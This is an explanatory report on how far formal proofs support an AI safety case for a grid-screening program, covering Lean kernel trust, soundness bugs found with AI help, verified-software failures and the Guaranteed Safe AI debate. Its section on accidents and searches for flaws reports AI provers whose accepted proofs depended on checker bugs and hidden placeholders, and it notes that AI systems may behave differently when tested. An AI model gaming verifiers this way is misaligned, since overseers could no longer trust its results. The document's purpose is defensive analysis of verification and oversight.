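Lean treats a statement as a type, or category of object, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes a pair, a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns the pair in the opposite order. The kernel works out the type of what the function returns, which is "B and A", and checks that it matches the statement. If the function didn't swap the pair, the kernel would get "A and B" and reject the proof. Likewise, a proof about all numbers is a function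 that takes any number and returns a proof for that number.

People rarely write these objects by hand. A theorem usually goes through these steps:

1. A person or an AI model writes a script that calls on tactics, which are programs that look for proof steps.
2. The tactics build a proof term, a complete derivation in Lean's core language.
3. The kernel checks every step of the term against a fixed set of rules.
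4. If all the steps pass, the kernel records the theorem, and later proofs can use it.
5. Anyone who wants a second opinion can export the term to a file and run a different checker on it.

*Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes a design in which a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proof terms. The tactics that generate these terms can be complicated, badly written or the work of an AI model, because the kernel should reject any bad term.

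Floris van Doorn guessed on Lean Zulip (2025) that Lean's official kernel has about 20,000 lines of code, and said that as far as he knew nobody had designed it to be as small as possible. Pollack wanted a checker that a reader could understand as directly as a proof in a journal. He recalls a remark that the code of an older system, NQTHM, was for years longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs. Hardly any regulators or insurers will read 20,000 lines of kernel code, so they have to judge the kernel by who wrote it, who has tried to break it, and whether other checkers agree with it.

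A single flaw in a kernel can be very serious. Suppose it lets the checker accept a proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. Because everything follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, an author can then use that proof to derive any other statement, including false ones.

### What the trusted base contains

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a result to hold. *Trust*, a guide to Lean's kernel, describes this base using a list by Mario Carneiro, who wrote one of the alternative checkers. For an exported proof, it includes Lean's logic, the program that checks the proof, the compiler that built that program, its libraries for large numbers and text, and the operating system and hardware. Without the export, the reader also relies on the parts of Lean that translate what a person types into the core language.

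A calculation inside a proof can add to the software that has to be trusted. Lean can compile the calculation and run it quickly instead of having the kernel check it step by step. The kernel then accepts the result without checking it, so a mistake in the compiler can lead Lean to accept a false theorem. According to Lean's manual, this shortcut appears in the list of axioms a proof depends on, and external checkers cannot check proofs that use it.

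Even if the vendor's proof describes the actual source code, the operator still relies on the compilers that turn that code into machine instructions. In Cedar's case, the proofs and the running program were in different languages, and only tests connected them.

Few mathematicians worry about the logic itself. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* cites his earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent if the usual axioms of set theory, plus some assumptions about very large infinite sets, are consistent. That proof does not directly cover some features of Lean 4, the current version.

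Independent checkers guard against flaws in any one checking program. If a second team writes its own checker in another programming language, a false theorem has to get past both. *Trust* compares the checkers to circles in a Venn diagram, where the reader relies only on the overlap being free of flaws. By late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs checkers on a shared set of tests, listed at least eleven, including one in assembly language. A few seem from their names to derive from nanoda, an established checker by Chris Bailey, so the eleven are probably not all independent.

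Pollack presents independent checking as his answer to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. People can publish checkers, referee them, and try them on each other's proofs, so confidence in a formal proof can grow gradually. He concedes to Tymoczko, however, that a checker runs on a physical machine, and that belief in the checker depends on empirical knowledge about that machine. A proof that the machine and its software are correct would not remove this dependence, because somebody would have to check that proof too, presumably with a computer. Pollack does not think this is a reason to reject machine-checked proofs, since anyone who has believed a proof and later found a mistake in it knows that reading doesn't give certainty either.

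### Evidence that does not transfer

The validity of a formal proof does not depend on who wrote it or why. This is not true of some other mathematical evidence, such as the results of a common test for prime numbers.

To test whether a large odd number *n* is prime, a computer picks a smaller number at random and does a calculation with it. If *n* is prime, it always passes. If *n* is not prime, at least three quarters of the possible choices make it fail, so its chance of passing 20 independent rounds is at most (1/4)²⁰, or less than one in a trillion. That is smaller than the chance of error in many proofs that mathematicians accept.

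"Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability" (Kenny Easwaran, 2009) discusses why mathematicians still don't count this as a proof. Easwaran calls a proof transferable if an expert can become convinced just by considering its steps. The record of a prime test is not transferable. The number 2047 is 23 × 89, but it passes the test when the chosen number is 2. An author who wanted people to believe that 2047 was prime could try many chosen numbers and publish only those for which it passed. A reader could confirm every calculation in the record and still be misled. The trillion-to-one figure depends on the choices having been random, and only the person who ran the test knows whether they were.

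Pollack made the same observation in 1997. If he tosses the coins himself, he may believe the result, but a written record of the tosses might be fake. The reader can repeat the test with their own random choices, or the author can use random numbers from a public source that nobody could have influenced.

An expert could check the vendor's theorem, which converts test results into an upper limit on missed faults, without trusting the vendor. But the expert would have to trust the vendor that the test cases were drawn at random, because the figures could look the same if the vendor had drawn several samples and kept the best. If the operator or its auditor drew the sample, the operator would not have to trust the vendor about this.

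### The record in 2026

According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. Lean 4 kept that kernel but added features to make it faster, and soundness bugs appeared. Carneiro found one of them while trying to prove his own checker correct. Rocq, an older proof assistant with a similar logic, had already had a series of such bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle, another long-established system, has had them too.

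In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for such flaws. The model found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq and three in unofficial Lean checkers, but none in Lean's official kernel. Someone deciding between the two systems could reasonably have counted this in Lean's favour.

A failed search for flaws in Lean's kernel cannot establish that the kernel has none. Kang and Kim (2026) explain why in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. One input that triggers a flaw is enough to show that a program has one, but the claim that a program has no flaw is about every possible input, so no list of failed attacks can prove it. Logicians call a claim that an example exists Σ₁ and a claim about every case Π₁, so the soundness of a kernel is a Π₁ claim. Kang and Kim count only a proof as assurance, which is stricter than most decisions require. A failed search does make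 a flaw less likely, by an amount that depends on how good the searcher is.

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only by running hostile code alongside the kernel, which already made cruder attacks possible. Comparator, the tool behind Lean's strictest check, was not vulnerable.

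A worse case came three days later, on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you keep halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the "disproof", and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

According to the Lean developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July, and the developers released a fix an hour later. Two unrelated bugs were involved. The official kernel did not check one part of certain definitions. Nanoda checked that part but omitted a comparison elsewhere, so the old version wrongly accepted the kind of expression that the proof contained there. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug,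 and a fix was available about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) add that the kernel bug could also be exploited against comparator.

Carneiro's checker was written in a different programming language from the official kernel, but it had the same flaw because its code for that kind of definition was a port of the official code.

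In August, the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) listed more soundness fixes, including another for a bug that affected users of comparator. In September, the notes on *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reported three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. Nanoda rejected the false proofs that exploited one of these flaws but accepted the one that exploited another. The third flaw was in how Lean managed memory, so it did not affect checkers built without Lean's runtime software.

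Also in September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof, a few lines long, with Lean's usual marks of approval. The flaw that allowed this was in a text-handling function outside Lean's kernel. A month earlier, Claude had spent eleven days on a genuine proof of the same theorem. A person who looked only at the marks could not have told the two proofs apart.

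### Accidents and searches for flaws

An honest mistake in a proof is unlikely to coincide with a flaw in the kernel, because the wrong step would have to trigger a rare bug and the bug would have to produce the conclusion the author wanted. Even then, a second checker would almost certainly reject the result. Pollack thought it "incredible" that independent computer systems would agree on an error, and this still seems right for accidental errors.

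Someone looking for flaws can study both checkers and build one file that gets past them, as the Collatz disproof did, so multiplying the checkers' separate error rates would greatly exaggerate the protection. They can also attack parts of the system that accidents rarely reach. Pollack thought readers should worry mainly about the checking program, because so many people use the layers beneath it and would notice if they failed. The memory flaw Selsam reported was in one of those layers. To exploit it, an attacker had to force a counter past its maximum on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, which an ordinary proof would almost never do by chance.

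An AI prover can search for flaws in the checking software without anyone intending it. Developers train these systems and select among their attempts according to what the software accepts, so an invalid proof that passes is treated the same as a valid one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that allowed one tactic to report success without giving the kernel a theorem to check. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on that bug.

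*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) measured the effect on 659 problems. With 32 attempts per problem, ordinary sampling appeared to solve 13 problems, but an audit found that four of the proofs depended on a hidden placeholder where an argument should have been. With 128 attempts, it appeared to solve 18, but eight of those proofs depended on the placeholder. Four times as much search therefore produced one more genuine solution and four more false ones. A stronger search method produced more false proofs, 11 at the smaller budget and 19 at the larger. The same audit found no such proofs from two other AI provers, so the problem depends on the model as well as on the amount of search.

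The vendor can therefore be honest and still supply a proof that exploits a flaw. Lean's manual is right to group unreviewed AI-generated proofs with proofs from people who cheat.

For accidental errors, it is usually enough to check that the kernel accepts the proof, list the axioms, and replay the stored proof. Protection against a search for flaws has to start before the proof is built, because building a Lean proof can run arbitrary code on the reader's computer. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tested language models on unsolved conjectures, compiled each submission in a sealed environment and checked it with a program called SafeVerify. SafeVerify compared the theorem with the team's own copy of the statement, replayed every part of the submission through a fresh kernel, and allowed only the three standard axioms. Anyone who relied on these results still had to trust the kernel, SafeVerify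 and the sealed environment.

Comparator works in a similar way and, according to Lean's package index, Reservoir, can now run nanoda as well as the official kernel. The sample settings leave nanoda off, so an operator who hears that a proof "passed comparator" should ask whether nanoda was on and which versions of both programs the vendor used. The Collatz disproof got past an out-of-date copy of nanoda, and a current one would have stopped it.

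The operator should also ask for the proof file and rerun the check, which may take only minutes, whenever Lean's developers fix a soundness bug. Ordinary tests of the screening program are useful too. If a tester finds even one forbidden command that the program allows, either the proof is invalid or the theorem does not describe the program that is running.

Carneiro listed three defences against bugs in the checkers themselves: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. He thought testing was the weakest against soundness bugs, because these bugs usually occur in situations the developers never considered. AI models have made testing more useful, because they can try many such situations. They also make it easier for a dishonest author to find a flaw before the developers do.

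### When experts also read the proof

In November 2026, AI systems proved several long-standing conjectures and supplied Lean versions of the proofs. One was VP ≠ VNP, roughly the claim that some polynomials whose values are easy to verify are too hard to compute with additions and multiplications alone. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes Anthropic's release, a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. No mathematician had checked the proof when it came out. OpenAI then released its own proof, also with a Lean version. Having two proofs gives a reader some protection against a flaw in either one, but less against a flaw in Lean, because both depend on it.

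The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture limits how much faster quantum computers can answer certain questions. An AI system proved it that month, and the proof passed Lean's check. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, reported that experts had also read and understood the proof.

The experts' reading adds a check that does not depend on the kernel. A proof that exploits a bug contains no mathematical reason for its conclusion, and an expert looking for one is likely to notice that it is missing. Experts in the field can also tell whether the formal statement is the conjecture that everyone had been trying to prove. The kernel checks every routine step, including those a tired expert might skip.

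The vendor's proof is unlikely to get as much attention as the Collatz disproof, which was sensational and in which somebody found the error within three days. A proof that a screening program blocks forbidden commands would surprise nobody, even if it were false, because everyone expects the program to work. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that few people read dull proofs, and independent checkers do not change that. The operator could pay for some of the missing scrutiny by hiring a Lean specialist with no connection to the vendor. The specialist would write the formal statement with the operator's engineers, run the checkers, and explain in ordinary language why the screening program cannot let a forbidden command through. If the specialist cannot find such an explanation in the proof, the operator should not rely on the proof yet.

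## Whether the proved statement is the safety claim

Suppose the Lean specialist finds nothing wrong. The vendor's proof is valid, and the formal statement matches the vendor's description of it. The operator now has good reason to believe something about a mathematical model. The safety case is about a real grid with people working on it, and getting from one to the other takes an argument like this:

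1. In the model, the screening program never allows a command that breaks a listed switching rule.
2. Any command that could do serious harm breaks at least one listed rule.
3. The model is accurate enough that a command which breaks no rule in the model breaks none on the real grid.
4. The parts that nobody has proved anything about, such as the compiler, the sensors and the software that delivers commands, behave as the proof requires.
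5. Therefore the agent cannot send a command that does serious harm.

The proof establishes only the first premise, and the operator's doubts about the others add up. If the operator assigns a one-in-a-million chance to the proof being invalid and a 5% chance to each of the other three premises being false, it can conclude only that there is at least an 85% chance that the agent cannot send a harmful command, and a better proof checker would hardly change that figure.

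Even the conclusion is narrower than the vendor's main claim. The agent can also do harm by sending no command, for instance by leaving a failing transformer in service, and a screening program that blocked every command would still satisfy the theorem.

### A verified library with two bugs

lean-zip is a version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct on their own. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, gives one of its main theorems. In words, if lean-zip compresses any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression setting, and then decompresses the result, it returns exactly the original data.

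The blogger removed the theorems and documentation from a copy of the code so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude then attacked the copy over a weekend. It ran 16 fuzzers, programs that repeatedly run software on altered inputs, for about 19 hours and a total of 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses in zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs outside it.

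Both bugs involved a 156-byte ZIP archive whose header gave a false size for the contents. Nobody had proved anything about lean-zip's archive parser, which reads such headers. The parser tried to reserve as much memory as the header specified, so the program crashed if that was several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The ordinary unzip program avoids this by first comparing the specified size with the size of the file.

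The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs use. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. If a header listed a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest whole number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the runtime then read the file into a space of about 23 bytes. Attackers often take over programs by writing past the end of a reserved space in this way. Every version of Lean 4 up to that date had the flaw.

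The unproved parts were partly to blame, but the theorem was also the wrong one for this danger. It covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, and an attacker sends a file that lean-zip never produced. Someone who opens files from strangers needs a theorem about every possible file, such as one stating that lean-zip always returns data or reports an error, and never reserves more than a specified amount of memory. The existing theorem also does not require compression, so a program that copied its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it, though lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format.

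The programming language, Lean, probably contributed as much to the verified code's clean result as the theorem did. Claude's assessment, made without information about the proofs, was that Lean's type system eliminates whole classes of bugs common in C programs. A Lean programmer gets much of that protection without proving anything about compression.

### Where verified systems have gone wrong

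Two older studies spent longer looking for bugs in verified software. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language whose developers had proved most of its steps correct. The team wrote a program called Csmith that generates random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

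"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a three-year project that reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. In CompCert, a partly verified compiler, the project found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads the programmer's text. One of them made a program treat −1 as greater than 1. About six years of processor time turned up no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified middle end, which optimises the program. Of the reported bugs, 49 were in GCC's middle end and 75 were in LLVM's.

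Two more CompCert bugs came from its model of the machine. One kind of instruction on the PowerPC chip has room for only a 16-bit number, and the model omitted that limit. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that the chip doesn't have, without contradicting its proof. The assembler, which runs next and was not proved correct, caught the error by rejecting the instruction.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months studying IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Their developers had proved that the systems follow difficult protocols correctly. The team found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.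 The team also looked specifically for bugs in the protocols and found none.

Most bugs in the connecting layer came from wrong assumptions about the environment the systems ran in. Verdi's developers assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, and the server crashed when only part of it had arrived. Chapar's proof holds only if the network never loses or repeats a message, but its servers used a kind of connection that can do both. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no bugs of this kind.

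Another crash happened in code that a tool had generated from verified code. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed the missing entries ran out of memory for its nested calls. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not account for how much memory a real computer has.

The most alarming fault was in IronFleet's build tool, which missed the error message if the theorem prover crashed and reported success, even for a program that asserted something false. Anyone relying on that report would have had no sign that the proof had not finished.

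These are three research prototypes and one compiler, and the people who searched them may have missed some bugs. Still, in all the studies, verification worked very well on the part it covered. The results also suggest that a reviewer with limited time should look at the kinds of components where bugs were found. Fonseca and colleagues note that these components usually came to a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on.

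### Specifications that ask for too little

One of the two specification bugs shows how a proof can leave out something everybody expects. A computer that gets no reply over a network usually resends its request, so a server may receive the same request twice. IronFleet's servers recognised repeats and carried out each request only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the altered program still passed verification.

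IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include it. They added a code comment saying so. They may be right about the definition, but a customer who had read only "verified" would probably have expected protection against repeated commands. On a grid, a repeated command to reverse a switch would undo the first one.

The experiment also suggests a test that a relying party can request, in which someone deliberately damages the program and checks whether verification fails. If the program still passes, the specification does not require whatever the damage removed. Fonseca and colleagues automated this test for IronFleet with random edits. They needed an average of 18, 377 or 8,015 attempts to rediscover the missing requirement, depending on which of three functions they targeted. They also proved, from the specification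 alone, that a single operation on a counter could leave it at any value. They recommend that people who did not write the specification build such tests.

This method finds only requirements that the program already meets. If the vendor never thought of a switching rule, it is missing from both the program and the specification, and damaging the program will not reveal it. The operator's own accident records are a better source for such rules. For each past accident that a switching command caused, somebody can check whether the listed rules would have forbidden that command.

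### The proposal for Guaranteed Safe AI

The grid example involves a small program that stands between an AI agent and the equipment. Some researchers want to build the safety of much more powerful AI on the same arrangement. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call their family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI". Each has three components:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain those effects are.
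- A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proposal therefore states its premises about the specification and the model explicitly, so that others can examine them. The main reason for it is distrust of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that a system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Their method does not require anyone to understand the AI system's internals, because the verifier can check each output instead.

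"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 1 model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At Level 3, human experts have audited the whole model, and at Level 4, somebody has proved that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Specifications run from Level 0 to Level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. The operator's switching rules belong at about Level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to state formally. An operator could reasonably ask a vendor which levels its proof depends on.

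Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that the world is too complicated to model. One of their answers is that the guarantee can take the model's errors into account. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If the system provably meets the specification in the model for *n* steps, it meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

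(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000, this gives at least 99% for 100 commands, but only about 37% for 10,000. The real figure may be much higher, because an error in the model doesn't always lead to harm. No proof can supply ε, so the operator has to estimate it by comparing the model's predictions with what the grid does, and few rare events will show up in that comparison.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer that an AI system capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. This argument has some force for deliberate harm but less for accidents, since a system can black out a town without having predicted anything. People may also be unable to audit a model that is accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that this trade-off is possible when the model includes human behaviour.

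Their last answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model they are at least written down. That seems right and is a good reason to want a world model, but writing the assumptions down doesn't show that they are true.

### Critics and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software testing library Hypothesis and says he likes formal verification, objects to claims about what it can do for AI in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He describes gaps between the properties people care about and the specification, between the specification and the program, and between the program and reality. In his view, a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

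Andrew Dickson makes a similar objection with an example from space flight. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their result covered bugs in that software, but not a broken transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

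In a related paper, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose machines that make DNA and provably cannot make anything dangerous. Both critics attack this proposal. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people could require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Omohundro replies that nobody proposed to prove which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a small program he calls a gatekeeper would stop the machine from making any others. Only the gatekeeper would need a proof, so the AI system that suggests sequences could be arbitrarily complex. This answers the objection about simulating bodies, but it leaves the hardest question, which sequences are safe, to the board. A relying party would therefore need grounds for trusting the board's list as well as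 the proof.

Nora Ammann, who wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple and others, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature is correct whether the actual temperature is 20 degrees or 49. Engineers can prove a system safe for the whole range without knowing the exact value. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and some things that can't.

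On the grid, for example, the model might treat every line as if a crew could be working on it until someone confirms that it is clear. The operator would not have to predict where people go, but the screening program would refuse many harmless commands, perhaps so many that staff would look for a way around it. The crews' safety would also depend on whether the confirmations were correct, and tired people communicating by radio can make mistakes.

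Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build overapproximations that are both sound and useful for the problems that matter most. He also complains that advocates use well-understood settings to show the method is feasible, but powerful general-purpose AI to show it is important. Ammann largely accepts that the method's scope is limited. She does not think it suits chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. She recommends it for fields with solid science behind them, such as electrical grids.

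They also disagree about monitoring. Ammann would have a monitor compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a simpler backup controller when they differ. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of anyone who promises certainty. But if the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, a monitor is the obvious way to detect when it no longer is.

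Omohundro's strongest argument is that powerful AI systems will find and exploit any weakness that a proof has not excluded. He may well be right, and Claude found the two bugs in lean-zip in only a weekend. But this is an argument that a proof is necessary, not that it is sufficient. lean-zip had proofs, and the bugs were just outside what they covered.

### The UK programme in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has put £59 million into developing these ideas. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple, its first director, advises it. In early 2024, ARIA planned to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

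The plan has since changed considerably. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had dropped a phase that would have funded a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple said ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected many of the necessary abilities to be developed without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking formal models. It also cancelled a planned round of funding for physical applications, though teams already working on them could finish their first phase.

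In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and makes cybersecurity the first application. In September, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed open funding for cybersecurity work. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, and they did not follow a failed attempt to model a power grid. But they move the programme towards problems where a world model is easiest to get right. For most software, the relevant world is a computer, which people designed and documented. The operator should not expect the programme to settle soon whether comparable guarantees are possible for a national grid.

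Ammann also lists a problem that affects every relying party, and that Dickson had raised as an objection. Someone who did not produce a proof needs a good reason to think the proof is about the system in front of them. For example, the vendor might have proved a theorem about version 3 of its screening program but installed version 4. Ammann treats this problem as an open research question when the parties also want to keep their systems secret.

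### What the relying party has to read

Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must examine those. Someone on the operator's side has to read both.

| What to read | What to ask | Who can judge |
|---|---|---|
| The switching rules, in Lean and in ordinary language | Which past accidents would these rules have allowed? | Control-room staff, with a Lean specialist |
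| The model of the grid and its stated assumptions | What can the real grid do that the model cannot represent? | Grid engineers, with the same specialist |
| The list of unproved parts between the sensors and the switches | What happens if a message is late, repeated, cut short or false? | A software engineer who tests networked systems |
| The record of how the vendor built the installed program | Is this the program in the theorem, and can a command bypass it? | A security engineer |

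The Lean specialist is the rarest of these people and, for much of the work, the least important. Someone fluent in Lean can say that a definition treats each power line as either open or closed, but it takes someone who has worked on the grid to object that a switch can stick halfway. The two have to work together, because neither is likely to find that mistake alone.

An operator needs more than the vendor's formal files to judge whether the proved statement is the safety claim. The operator also needs an ordinary-language version of every rule and assumption, and a plain list of what nobody has proved. The operator should ask for a few demonstrations too. The vendor could remove a safeguard from a copy of the screening program and show that verification then fails. The vendor should also show that some useful commands get through, since a program that blocks everything would pass verification.

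Some of the reading will need repeating whenever the grid changes, because the old proof will still pass every check.

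## What neural network verifiers prove and where they have been wrong

The vendor's safety case also cites a neural network verifier's report on the fault detector. The detector's numerical weights come from training, so there are no written rules to inspect. A verifier tries to prove something about the trained network's outputs for a whole range of inputs at once.

### The robustness property

Most such proofs concern local robustness. Let *f* be the network, *x* one particular input, ε a distance and *S* the set of allowed outputs. The property is:

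for every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖∞ ≤ ε, *f*(*x′*) is in *S*.

The condition on *x′* allows every number in the input to change at once, each by at most ε. For the fault detector, *x* would be the readings from one recorded fault, and *S* would be the outputs that raise the alarm. For an image classifier, *S* would be the outputs that give the correct label the highest score.

Tests can't establish this because they can't cover every possible input. If the detector takes ten readings, testing every combination of just 100 values for each would take 10²⁰ tests, and the values in between would still be untested.

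The property covers only the inputs on the list and their close neighbours. It does not cover a new kind of fault whose readings are unlike any recorded one. A detector that always raised the alarm would also have the property. ε may also be very small; one benchmark for indoor robots includes camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. The operator therefore has to compare ε with the errors its own sensors make, including the error when a sensor fails and reads zero. Whether robustness is enough for safety is part of the wider question of whether the proved statement matches the safety claim.

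### A network with two neurons

Suppose a tiny detector takes one reading, *x*. The recorded fault has *x* = 0, and ε is 1, so *x* can be anything from −1 to 1. The network has two neurons, each of which outputs zero whenever its input is negative:

*a* = max(0, *x*)

*b* = max(0, −*x*)

*y* = 1.5 − *a* − *b*

The detector raises the alarm if *y* is above zero. The verifier has to show that this happens for every *x* in the range.

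The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest values each part of the network could take. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so *y* is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. A *y* of −0.5 would mean no alarm, so this bound doesn't prove that the alarm sounds. It isn't a counterexample either, because *a* and *b* can't both be 1 for the same *x*, so *y* never gets that low.

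Branch-and-bound divides the problem and tries again on each part:

1. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *b* is 0 and *a* is at most 1, so *y* is at least 0.5.
2. If *x* is between −1 and 0, then *a* is 0 and *b* is at most 1, so *y* is again at least 0.5.

The two cases cover the whole range, so the detector always raises the alarm.

Tighter bounds can make the split unnecessary. Over this range, *a* is at most (1 + *x*)/2 and *b* is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the *x*, so *a* + *b* is at most 1 and *y* is at least 0.5. The leading tools use straight-line bounds like these and split only where the bounds are too loose.

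Splitting takes a lot of computation. A neuron like *a* needs a split only if its input could be either positive or negative, but 30 such neurons can produce 2³⁰ cases, more than a billion. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes this exponential growth and how verifiers tighten the bounds after each split to limit it. Verifiers still often run out of time, so a run can end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A run without an answer is not evidence of either safety or danger.

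### What verifiers can handle

Researchers have compared these tools since 2020 in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 benchmarks, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters (the numbers set during training) to 138 million. Many of the properties concern the robustness of image classifiers. Others limit the error of a network that looks up database records, or require one output to rise whenever a certain input rises. Two benchmarks close to the operator's business involve a network that recommends settings for a power grid and one that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts.

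The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, including 68 of the 69 about power grids. Second place went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code.

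The number of parameters in a network doesn't reliably predict whether a verifier can handle it. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on the largest network, an image classifier, but some of those problems allow only one pixel to change. It solved just 123 of 200 problems on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers, the design behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound. The language model in the vendor's agent is probably at least a thousand times larger than anything in the competition, so the operator shouldn't expect a comparable proof about it soon.

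Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but it may then make more mistakes. In figures from Ladner and colleagues, one network labelled 83.5% of small test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would keep their correct label if each colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. The operator should ask for the detector's ordinary accuracy alongside the verifier's report, because a detector trained to be easier to verify may miss more faults.

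### False reports of success

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. Most verifiers rest on a mathematical argument that their method is sound, but programmers can still make mistakes when they implement the method.

In the 2023 competition, the team behind the Marabou verifier reported proofs for every problem in the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool could find a counterexample to any of them. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an outside program for solving equations. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses this episode to explain that when one tool reports a proof and the others reach no result, the competition has nothing to check the proof against, because nobody knows the right answers to the hardest problems.

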